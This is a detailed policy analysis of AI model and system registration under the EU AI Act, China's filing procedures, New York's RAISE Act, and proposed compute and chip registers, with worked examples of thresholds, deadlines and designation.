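Under the AI Act, providers don't have to submit most other technical information until the AI Office asks for it. Providers of the most powerful models must prepare documentation on the model's architecture, size, training data, compute, energy use and evaluations, and keep it up to date. The AI Office therefore doesn't have to store sensitive material before it needs it, but it has to know when to ask. The Commission must protect trade secrets and confidential business information when it publishes its list of models, and the Act doesn't require the list to include compute figures.

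### What a fuller model register would add

The 2023 proposal by Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly and the 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues would have collected much of this technical information at registration. The items differ a good deal in what they let a regulator do and in what they would cost a developer:

| Item | Decision it supports | Cost of supplying it | Harm from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
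| Training compute | Whether the model crosses a threshold | Low, once the developer has calculated it | Moderate: rivals learn roughly what the model cost |
| Size in parameters | Whether the compute figure is plausible | Very low | Moderate: rivals can estimate the cost of running the model |
| Architecture | Which formula to use when checking compute | Low for an outline, high for a full description | High for a full description, which rivals could copy |
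| Training data | Whether to look into copyright, privacy or hazardous material | High for a full inventory | High: it could expose commercial deals and methods |
| Evaluation results | Which models need closer study | Low for existing results, high for new tests | Low for scores, high for prompts that produced dangerous answers |

Compute and model size are the most useful details to require for the burden they impose. A regulator that has both, along with the number of training tokens, can check a developer's claim that its model falls below a threshold. For this check, it needs only an outline of the architecture, such as whether the model is dense or a mixture of experts. A detailed design would be another secret for DIGIT to protect and would not help it decide anything, because it has no power to reject a registration over how a model works.

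Data is harder to deal with because a full inventory for a large language model could list billions of web pages, more than a small office could read. A one- or two-page summary of the main sources would be enough to show, for example, that a developer had trained its model on a large collection of virology papers. The regulator could then ask about that collection.

Evaluation results come closest to what a regulator most wants to know, but McKernon and colleagues thought safety testing was still immature. Regulators could ask for the results developers already have, without prescribing tests that may soon be out of date. The register should leave out the successful prompts, because criminals could use them. For example, a score can warn a regulator that a model can help with dangerous laboratory work without revealing the exact questions that obtained the help.

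### Public list or confidential file

Hadfield and colleagues wanted their register to be confidential. Developers will volunteer more detail if their rivals can't read it, and publication would particularly help the companies that already keep up by copying the leaders. But outsiders can't easily check a confidential register. The regulator can't tell from a register alone which companies failed to file. Publishing the list partly makes up for this, because a customer, competitor or employee may notice that a company is missing and alert the regulator.

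Confidential files can also leak. A breach of DIGIT's disclosure statements would reveal some investors and phone numbers, while a breach of a full model register could expose every leading developer's methods at once. New York tells DIGIT to give only authorised staff access to reports on internal use. It also lets DIGIT share these reports with other government bodies. The reports remain exempt from the freedom of information law there, but each transfer creates another copy to protect.

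New York and the EU both mix the two approaches by publishing names and keeping most of the rest private. They could publish somewhat more without much risk by giving ranges instead of exact figures. For example, the EU's list could place each model in a band of training compute, such as 10^25 to 10^26 or 10^26 to 10^27 operations. This would help firms that modify other people's models, because the Commission's one-third rule depends on the original model's compute. A firm that had used 2 × 10^25 operations to modify a model with systemic risk, and could not find out or estimate the original figure, would be over the substitute limit of 3.3 × 10^24 and would have to notify the Commission. If the list put the original model in the higher band, the firm's limit would be at least 3.3 × 10^25, and it would know it had nothing to file. The original developer would reveal its training compute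 only to within a factor of ten.

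## How a regulator decides that a model is covered

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, but the provider may try to overturn the presumption. Under *Article 51*, the European Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as covered if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

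### From the estimate to the decision

Suppose a company estimates on 1 March that training a planned model will take 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks, so by 15 March. Training begins on 10 March and runs at a steady rate for 80 days, so the model passes the 10^25 FLOP threshold on 19 April. The notification is due five weeks earlier because the two weeks run from the day the company knows the model will pass the threshold. The company files through EU SEND, the secure platform named in the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

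The company can accept the classification or send arguments against it with the notification. Article 52 allows such arguments to succeed only "exceptionally". The most promising one is that the model does not or will not match the most advanced models. In theory, the company can also concede that its model matches them and argue that it presents no systemic risk for some other reason. That is much harder, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission won't count safety measures, such as training the model to refuse questions about nerve agents. According to the Commission's answers to common questions, the company would have to show that the model was harmless with every safeguard removed.

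The burden of proof is on the provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider needs arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, so the model stays classified if the evidence is evenly balanced. This seems fair, because only the provider has the model and the test results.

Providers should send whatever they know about the model's capabilities, including benchmark results. If the model does not exist yet, they can send forecasts, such as extrapolations from smaller models. The guidelines also strongly advise them to describe the model's architecture, size, training data and methods, the tools it will use, and how much text it can process at once. A provider that wants to avoid the classification therefore has to reveal far more than one that accepts it, because an ordinary notification needs little beyond the compute estimate and the method used to calculate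 it.

Forecasts of a model's capabilities are weak evidence, because reinforcement learning after pretraining can make the model far more capable, as it did with OpenAI's o1. The Commission can consider results that arrive after the notification. When the evidence is uncertain, its decision can set conditions for reassessing the model.

The standard for "most advanced" also changes over time, because the Commission compares the model with others at the time of notification. The Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold as well. When GPT-4 was new, a provider would have struggled to argue that a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations was not among the most advanced. It has a much better case if the leading models now use ten times as much. The provider would still have to tell a regulator that its new model is well behind the competition, which may be awkward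 if it advertises the model as one of the best.

### Duties before and after the decision

Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to rule on the arguments, and sending them does not suspend the provider's duties. In the example, the extra duties for models with systemic risk begin on 19 April. The company must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

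If the Commission accepts the arguments on 1 July, these duties end after 73 days, when the company hears of the decision. If it rejects them, the duties have applied since 19 April, and a company that put off its risk assessment until the ruling would have been in breach the whole time. If the Commission accepted the arguments before 19 April, the extra duties would never begin, so a company with a good case has reason to file as early as it can.

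Before rejecting a company's arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft of its decision, let it respond and give it access to the file, except for other parties' secrets. The Commission must give reasons for its final decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

A provider whose case the Commission accepts still has the ordinary duties for general-purpose models, such as publishing a summary of its training data. It must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, or if it learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete or wrong. A long new round of reinforcement learning could well count as a substantial change. The Commission can then reverse its acceptance.

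| Route to classification | When the extra duties begin | What can end them, apart from a court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Notification, arguments accepted | When the model passes 10^25 FLOP | The acceptance, once the provider hears of it |
| Notification, arguments rejected | When the model passes 10^25 FLOP | New information that changes the Commission's mind |
| Designation after a failure to notify | When the model met the legal condition, however long ago | Article 52 sets out no specific route |
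| Designation under Annex XIII | When the provider hears of the designation | A successful request for reassessment |

### Designation without a notification

The Commission can use one of its two powers to designate a model when a provider should have notified it and did not. According to *Recital 113*, which explains this power and is reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the power also covers models that nobody had previously known to meet the requirements. The duties then apply from the day the model first met the requirements, and the provider may also be fined.

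The Commission's other power is to designate models that are below the threshold but equivalent in capabilities or impact to the most advanced models. In this case the provider has done nothing wrong, and its duties begin only when the Commission informs it of the designation.

For this second kind of designation, the Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces. Several concern the model's size and training, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the compute used, which the Commission may also infer from the cost, duration or energy use of training. Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and whether it handles special material such as biological sequences. The last two are the numbers of registered business users and end-users,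 which measure the model's reach.

The annex's only figure is 10,000 registered business users in the EU. If at least that many have access to a model, the Commission presumes that it has a high impact on the European market. The Commission would not necessarily designate a mediocre translation model with 12,000 business customers, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria, and a designation based on popularity alone would fit badly with a definition of systemic risk that depends on high-impact capabilities. Counting registered users also works poorly for open models, which businesses may be able to download without registering.

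The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing score, so the Commission can respond to kinds of model that nobody foresaw when the Act became law in 2024. This also means a provider can't work out in advance whether its model qualifies.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission can begin a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they were appointed on 1 June 2026, ten months after the notification duty began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, and its members include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

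Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members to approve an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

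The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to request information, evaluate the model or demand changes. If it decides not to use any of them, it closes the alert. The two weeks begin only when the alert is complete, and the Office can suspend the period by asking for more information. There is no deadline for designating the model, so the Office can start investigating a model soon after an alert and still take months to decide whether to designate it.

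The experts may have trouble proving their suspicions. To keep them independent, the regulation bars them from working for AI providers during their term, so they will often have to rely on public tests and published documents. If a third of the members agree, they can ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider, but the AI Office may refuse if it considers the request unnecessary or disproportionate.

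The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 to discuss self-improving AI and models that had escaped their developers' control. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, last updated on 5 November, records the meeting but does not mention an alert.

### Hearing, reassessment and the courts

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to be heard before an EU institution takes an individual measure that would affect them adversely. A provider should therefore be able to comment on a proposed designation, as it can on a draft rejection, even though Article 52 of the AI Act does not mention a hearing before a designation.

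A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for reassessment after six months. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could apply from 1 September. If the Commission reassessed the model and confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could apply again from 1 June 2028. The Commission must consider each request but may decide not to reassess the model.

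A provider requesting reassessment must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the designation. For example, it might argue that newer models are now far more advanced than its own, which matters because the standard for "most advanced" rises over time. The provider can't use reassessment to argue that the Commission misread the original evidence.

A provider would need to take that argument to court. Under the EU's treaties, a company can ask the General Court to annul a decision addressed to it, normally within two months of learning of it, and can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A provider that waits six months for reassessment will therefore have missed the deadline to challenge the original designation. The duties still apply during the case unless the judges suspend them. EU courts have traditionally given the Commission some latitude on complex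 technical questions, so a provider probably has a better chance of winning if it can show that the Commission ignored evidence or denied it a hearing than if it disputes what a benchmark score means.

### A large model that does one thing well

Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that transcribes speech and can do nothing else competently. This is twice the threshold for presuming systemic risk, but the rules on systemic risk apply only to general-purpose models. The guidelines give the example of a transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP. That model meets the Commission's usual test for a general-purpose model because it generates text and is above 10^23 FLOP, but the Commission would still consider it too narrow to be one. The same reasoning applies at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company does not have to notify the Commission or rebut a presumption of systemic risk.

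The result changes if the model is excellent at transcription and adequate at translating, summarising and answering questions. A model that performs a wide range of tasks competently is general-purpose, even if it excels at only one. The company must then notify the Commission, and it can argue that the model is well behind the leaders at everything except transcription. That argument has a good chance of success, though the model's compute is twice the threshold, which counts against the company.

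A company that wrongly decides its model is too narrow to be general-purpose has failed to notify, and its duties date from the day the model passed the threshold. If there is real doubt, the company should notify and explain why it thinks the model isn't general-purpose and why the model lacks high-impact capabilities even if it is.

A model whose only skill is finding and exploiting flaws in software could be very dangerous and still be too narrow for these rules. The Commission could not designate such a model, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

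### A small model that matches the leaders

Suppose a developer trains a model by distilling a much stronger one, using 5 × 10^24 operations, half the threshold. The new model matches the leading models on most tests. Whether the rules already cover the new model depends partly on who made the stronger one.

A small model may already be covered if its developer distilled it from its own larger model, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. The Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model, and mentions distillation as a technique that makes models hard to separate. The developer could argue that the small model is separate because it had its own large pretraining run, and the Commission's guidelines don't settle that point.

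A developer that distils a stronger model from another company has to know which computation counts. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge, the count for a distilled version must include the compute used to train the original. This makes sense for quantisation, which stores an existing model's parameters less precisely, because the developer is still using those parameters. For distillation, it conflicts with the Commission's answers, which let a developer that trains on another model's output leave out the compute used to train that model. The Commission's reading is safer to follow.

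The developer must count the computation used to generate private training examples. If the figure of 5 × 10^24 covers only training, and generating the examples took another 6 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the developer must notify.

If the total is 5 × 10^24, the Commission does not expect a notification unless it has designated the model. But Article 52 of the Act requires a notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, and a model that matches the most advanced models has them by definition, whatever its compute. The Commission has in effect narrowed a duty based on capability to one based on compute. That makes the duty easier to follow, and the Commission would find it hard to fine a developer that relied on its advice, but the Court of Justice could still read the Act differently.

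The only remaining route is designation, and the case for it is strong. The model's compute and perhaps its size weigh against it, but the annex also lists benchmarks, autonomy and tools, and on those criteria the model is equivalent to models the Commission already covers.

Designation is slow because someone has to notice the model, gather evidence, investigate, draft a decision and hear the developer's reply before the extra duties begin. If this took five months from release, the developer would have no legal duty during that time to assess the model's systemic risks. If the developer had also published the weights, thousands of people might have copied them by then, and imposing duties later would not retrieve those copies. Distillation and better algorithms are making capable models below the threshold more common, so the Commission will need to designate models more often than it would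 have in 2024, or lower the threshold.

### What the Commission has made public

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. As of early December 2026, sixteen months after the notification duty began, no such list appears to be public. There is also no public record that the Commission has accepted or rejected a provider's arguments, or designated a model.

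Providers may have filed many notifications, and even contested some, without this becoming public. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those discussions fall short. The Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, but the Commission did not name the recipients, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

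Some well-known models could also be missing from a list for a legitimate reason. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 need not comply until 2 August 2027. Because the Commission treats all versions from one pretraining run as the same model, a version released in 2026 under a new name may also have until then. Outsiders often can't tell whether the later deadline applies, since companies rarely disclose which pretraining run a product came from.

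Without the list, some firms that modify other companies' models may not know which limit applies to them. A firm that can't find out or estimate the original model's compute has to use a substitute limit, which is a hundred times higher if the original has systemic risk. The Act lets the Commission protect trade secrets in the list, but this hardly explains why it can't publish the names of models already on sale.

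### Self-classification in New York

New York's RAISE Act has no equivalent of Article 52. A developer decides for itself whether it must register, based on whether it has trained a frontier model and whether its group's revenue exceeded $500 million. The Act sets out no procedure for asking DIGIT to rule on coverage or for arguing that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is harmless. If DIGIT disagrees with a developer that hasn't registered, the dispute may first surface when DIGIT seeks a penalty.

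The state's general law on administrative procedure offers a partial substitute. Anyone can petition a New York agency for a declaratory ruling on whether a statute applies to them. Such a ruling binds the agency unless a court sets it aside, though the agency may decline to issue one. A developer unsure whether synthetic data counts towards its total could petition for a ruling, but it would have to describe its position to the office that might later penalise it.

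### Comparing the three ways of deciding

Self-classification is quick and costs the regulator almost nothing. It works well for facts that are easy to check, such as revenue, but badly for questions on which honest experts could disagree. A developer that estimates 9.6 × 10^25 operations has an incentive to resolve doubtful points in its own favour, and if it concludes that it isn't covered, it files nothing for DIGIT to review. The uncertainty also hurts developers, who may learn that they were wrong only when the state takes action against them.

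The EU's rebuttable presumption partly solves this problem by making the party with the evidence produce it. It also saves the regulator a great deal of work, because the regulator has to examine only the models whose providers object. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the Office's safety unit at just over 40 people, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies. If the Office had to decide on each model individually, and each decision took four specialists three months, 30 models would take 30 person-years, or about three-quarters of that unit's time for a year.

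But the presumption still relies on the provider to first estimate its own compute and decide whether its model is general-purpose. A provider that gets either wrong may never file. The presumption also becomes less accurate as the threshold ages, because it still covers large models whose capabilities have fallen behind and misses smaller models that have caught up.

Of the three methods, only case-by-case designation can cover the distilled model, because the regulator assesses what a model can do. It is also the slowest method, and the regulator needs evidence that the company may be reluctant to provide. Singling out one company can cause political trouble too, as many of the likely candidates are American and, according to AP, recent EU antitrust fines had already irked President Trump. A regulator worried about such reactions may hesitate to designate a model even when the technical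 case is good.

The EU's combination is better than any one of these methods alone if the Commission is willing to designate models, but nothing public yet shows that it is. New York could fix much of its weakness without copying the whole procedure. For example, it could require any large company with an estimate above 5 × 10^25 operations to send DIGIT its calculation, and give DIGIT 60 days to disagree. DIGIT would then see the doubtful cases, and a developer just below the threshold would have an answer it could rely on.

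## Registering systems by what they are used for

A register based on training compute leaves out an ordinary program for sorting job applications, no matter how many applicants the program rejects. The EU covers such programs by requiring providers to register AI systems intended for any of the uses on a statutory list. China bases registration on public reach, meaning whether a service could sway public opinion or move people to act together.

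Both mainly register systems, the working products built around a model, and a single model can sit inside hundreds of them.

### The uses on the EU's list

Annex III of the AI Act names eight areas and, within each, the particular uses that count as high-risk:

| Area | Examples | Where the provider registers |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, reading emotions | EU database, in a closed section if for policing or borders |
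| Critical infrastructure | Safety controls for road traffic, water or electricity | National register |
| Education | Deciding admissions, scoring exams | EU database |
| Employment | Sorting CVs, deciding promotions, monitoring staff | EU database |
| Essential services | Deciding on welfare benefits, scoring credit | EU database |
| Law enforcement | Judging the reliability of evidence | EU database, closed section |
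| Migration and borders | Assessing asylum applications | EU database, closed section |
| Justice and elections | Helping judges research the law, influencing votes | EU database |

Under Article 49, the provider must register itself and the system before putting it on the market or into service. Anyone can read and search the entries outside the closed section, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*, which reproduces the Act's rules on the database. An entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, and a short description of the data it uses and how it works.

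Public authorities must also register their own use of a high-risk system, but private companies do not have to. A job applicant will therefore be able to look up a hiring tool and its maker, but not whether a particular supermarket uses it.

A review of AI registers by the research organisation Convergence Analysis (2024) described the EU database as fairly light tracking, useful mainly as a contact directory. That is roughly accurate for providers' entries, but public authorities must add more, including a summary of how they expect the system to affect people's fundamental rights.

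### Providers that exempt themselves

A system can be on the Annex III list and still escape the high-risk rules. Article 6(3) exempts it if it poses no significant risk of harm, which depends on meeting at least one of four conditions. The system must be intended to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as copying details from CVs into a table
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter
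- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's unusual grades, without replacing human review
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating the documents

The exemption is never available if the system profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate them.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, interpret the exemption narrowly. According to *Employment Spotlight*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, most AI used for recruitment or managing staff evaluates individuals from their personal data, so much of it can't qualify. Having a person approve the results doesn't by itself make a system eligible. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, warns that the draft presumes even targeted job advertising and shift-scheduling software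 to be high-risk.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. Article 6(4) requires it to write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and to show the assessment to a national authority on request. A provider that concludes its system is not high-risk must still register it under Article 49(2).

That last duty helps an authority find companies that wrongly claim to be exempt. Suppose 100 companies sell recruitment software in the EU, and 40 of them decide that they are exempt. If all 100 register, an authority can look up the 40, see which condition each relies on and ask for the most doubtful assessments. If only the other 60 register, the authority can still demand an assessment from any exempt company it has heard of, but it has no list of them. It couldn't tell from the register whether a missing company had stretched the exemption or simply sold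 no recruitment software.

Article 80 of the Act lets national authorities re-examine a system that its provider has classified as not high-risk, and names the database as a source for their checks.

### The attempt to drop the duty

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing registration for self-exempted systems, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It argued that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that by definition posed no significant risk. Providers would still have had to document their assessments, and authorities could still have asked to see them.

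The phrase "by definition" weakens this argument, because the provider has judged its own system not to pose a significant risk and nobody has checked that judgment. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected to the proposal, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The Commission's position also conflicts with the Act's original reasoning. Under Recital 131, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 71*, providers claiming the exemption should register to help the authorities in their work and to make AI more transparent to the public.

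Parliament and the member states' governments kept the registration duty in the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament gave the law its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The governments approved it on 29 June. Its recitals call registration of these systems "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

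The Commission did get the form shortened. Under the amendments, a provider that exempts itself no longer has to summarize its reasons or list the member states where it sells the system, which were two of the nine required items. The provider must still identify itself, describe the system's purpose and name the condition it relies on.

EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, welcomes that the duty survives but expects the shorter form to make systems hard to track across countries. A campaigner in Portugal, for example, will see that a company considers its welfare software exempt, but not why, or whether the software was on sale in Portugal. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but the public has no right to do so.

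The deletions probably save providers little, because they must write the assessment anyway and ought to know where they sell their products. The database will still show who has claimed the exemption, which was the main issue.

### When EU registration begins

The amending regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. It does not postpone the duty to register, which is in Section 5 of that chapter, or the rules on the database, which are in a different chapter. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71* still gives 2 August 2026 as the date on which the database article takes effect. However, the date usually given for the start of registration is 2 December 2027, the new date for high-risk systems under Annex III.

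The journalist Henning (2026), in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, observed that companies might formally have to register from August 2026. They would have had nowhere to do it, because the Commission doesn't expect to set up the database until the second half of 2027. A trial version, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, is online and labelled "POC", the usual abbreviation for proof of concept.

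The better reading is that nobody has to register before 2 December 2027. Registration depends on a system's status under Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk and which are exempt. Article 6 is in Section 1, so no system has that status until Section 1 applies. Article 111(2), which was also amended, exempts from the Act any high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless its design later changes significantly. It would make little sense to require registration of such a system in 2026 and then excuse it from everything else.

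Article 111(2) will keep many systems out of the database for much longer. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the AI Act, told Soares (2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*) that a hiring system marketed before 2 December 2027 might remain outside the Act indefinitely. Critics of the delay expect some companies to rush products to market before then. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

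### China's algorithm filings

China's rules apply to services with "public opinion properties" or the capacity for social mobilisation, regardless of how many operations were used in training. Security rules from 2018 define this category broadly. It includes forums, chat groups, short video, live streaming and similar services, as well as anything else that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or could move people to take a particular action.

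The first filing procedure, in force since March 2022, covers recommendation algorithms. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a Chinese law firm's overview, lists five types: algorithms that generate content, personalise it, rank it, filter search results, or make scheduling decisions such as assigning drivers to orders. Within ten working days of starting the service, the provider enters its name, field of application, algorithm type and a self-assessment report in an online system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. If the papers are complete, the CAC has 30 working days to issue a filing number and publish the entry. The provider must then display the number on its website or app.

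In the self-assessment report, the provider explains how the algorithm works, what data it uses, how somebody might abuse it and what safeguards are in place. The public sees only a short description of the algorithm and its purpose.

In January 2023, rules extended the procedure to "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Both the companies that supply the underlying technology and those that offer the service to users must file.

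### The separate procedure for generative AI

Since August 2023, services that generate content for the public have had to follow a separate, heavier procedure under a set of interim measures. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide from a consultancy that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market, describes two routes. A company that develops or fine-tunes its own model must complete a full filing. A company whose app only calls a model that has already completed one needs a simpler registration with the local regulator.

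Filing also starts at the CAC's local office, which examines the application before the national regulator does. The company must assess the safety of its training data and the model's answers. Guidance issued in 2024, since replaced by a national standard, called for testing the model on at least 1,000 questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of them. Many of the risks tested for were political, such as content that undermines the socialist system.

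The official totals have grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) reports the regulator's latest count, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025. Companies completed 497 filings and 520 registrations in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 filings and 330 registrations in all of 2025.

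These figures count entries in the register, not models or companies. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 Chinese filings, found that the register usually records a family of models once. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry although they are quite different models. The register also omits models that a company uses only internally. A Chinese laboratory could therefore run the country's most capable model for its own research without filing anything, whereas New York's law would require a large developer in the same position to register.

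### How far filing works as approval

The Chinese word for these procedures, *bei'an*, means putting something on record, and Chinese law uses a different word for a licence. The name fits recommendation algorithms reasonably well, since providers can file after the service has started, but it is misleading for generative AI. Qian notes that companies must file public-facing models before launch, and the consultancy warns foreign companies in its guide that the procedure can affect a product's design, hosting and launch date. The consultancy sells help with filing, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty, but other evidence supports its warning.

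In February 2026 Beijing's city government announced that it had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by giving companies one-on-one guidance, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Recording a name and address wouldn't take that long, so officials are presumably also asking companies to change things.

Apple's experience also suggests this. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026), a news report, says the company received regulatory "approval" in July to offer its AI features on iPhones. In November Shanghai's regulator announced a further registration for tablets and laptops. Chinese users were due to get the features in December.

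The full filing for generative AI is therefore close to a licence, but it is hard to tell how strict it is. The regulator lists the services that complete the filing but not those that fail or are withdrawn, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. More than a thousand services have completed it, so the regulator isn't reserving permission for a few favoured companies.

A filing number is also weak evidence that a service is safe in other respects. In 2026 Chinese police inspected registered models and services and found problems with the sourcing, labelling or use of training data at more than 60 per cent of the companies, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms* (2026). Most operators had put their security effort into preventing inappropriate answers, as one would expect from companies preparing for a test of their models' answers.

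### A recruitment tool in three jurisdictions

Suppose a laboratory with $5 billion in revenue trains a general-purpose model using 3 × 10^26 operations. A software firm uses the model through an API, without fine-tuning it, to build a recruitment tool. The tool interviews applicants by text on an employer's website and ranks them. The firm first markets the tool in January 2028. In China, the tool uses a Chinese laboratory's model that has already completed its filing.

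| Party | EU | China | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Notifies the Commission of the model, but does not register the tool | Has filed its model as a generative AI service | Registers itself as a large frontier developer |
| Software firm | Registers itself and the tool in the EU database | Registers the application with the local regulator | Nothing |
| Private employer | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
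| City council as employer | Registers its use of the tool | Not applicable | Nothing |

In the EU, the software firm can't use the exemption, because ranking applicants means evaluating them from their personal data. A separate product that only copied dates and qualifications from CVs into a table might qualify. The law firm Freshfields cites converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. The software firm would still have to document its reasoning and register the product as exempt. But if the same component fed the ranking tool, the draft guidelines would treat it as part of the high-risk system unless it was genuinely separable and did not contribute to the ranking.

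An employer can also become a provider if its recruiters set up a general chatbot to rank candidates. This gives the chatbot a high-risk purpose, so under Article 25 the employer takes on the provider's duties, including registration. According to the law firm Steptoe, the chatbot's original provider must then help with documents and technical access, unless it has expressly ruled out high-risk uses. Many employers who do this will probably not realise that they must register the system.

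In China, the outcome depends more on who uses the tool and which model it runs on. An employer that built the tool only for its own recruiters would generally have nothing to file, because the service would not be open to the public. If the software firm fine-tuned the model, it would need a full filing of its own. If the firm built the tool on an American model that had never been through the Chinese procedure, it could not simply register the application and would have to switch models or attempt a full filing.

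In New York State, the RAISE Act register would contain the laboratory's name but nothing about the tool. A separate New York City law requires employers to publish the results of a bias audit before they use such a tool, but it doesn't require anyone to register it.

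## Registering computing clusters, cloud customers and chips

New York and the EU learn about a powerful model mainly from the company that trained it. A hardware register would give a regulator another source of information, because the companies that own, rent out or sell the chips would have to report too. Most designs for such a register are still proposals:

| Design | Who reports | What the authority learns | Position in early December 2026 |
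|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster reports (US order of 2023, proposed rule of 2024) | Owners of very fast clusters | Who has enough chips to train a leading model | Order revoked, rule never in force |
| Cloud identity checks (US proposal of January 2024) | Cloud companies | Which foreign customers train large models | Not in force |
| Customer checks under export rules (US, November 2026) | Chip suppliers and foreign data centres | Which data centres serve companies from China and other restricted countries | In force since 19 November |
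| Chip location checks (US Chip Security Act) | Chip exporters and manufacturers | Whether exported chips are where they should be | Bill before Congress |
| International chip register | Governments and chip owners | Who holds advanced chips in each country | Academic proposal |

### Why register hardware

Large clusters are hard to hide, and few companies can build them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected that regulators would need to watch only five to ten of the biggest companies. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three firms worldwide, whereas each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield calculated that if training compute kept growing at its recent rate, the data centre for a leading model in 2030 would use five gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million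 people.

A developer needs a computing cluster before it can train a model. Construction and chip deliveries take many months, so a regulator that knows about a cluster can contact its owner well before training begins. The EU's notification duty gives much less warning, because developers often know only a few weeks before the main training run that a model will cross the threshold.

### From a cluster's speed to a model's total

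Hardware rules set their thresholds in operations per second, while the laws on models use a total. To convert one into the other, a regulator needs to assume a level of utilisation:

days needed = total operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 86,400)

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, the threshold in the US proposals, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, if it ran at full speed. At a more realistic 40 per cent utilisation it would take 29 days. The table uses the same utilisation and counts each Nvidia H100 chip as 10^15 FLOP/s:

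| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | H100 chips | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1,000 | 289 days | About 8 years |
| 10^19 | 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 3.2 × 10^19 | 32,000 | 9 days | 90 days |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

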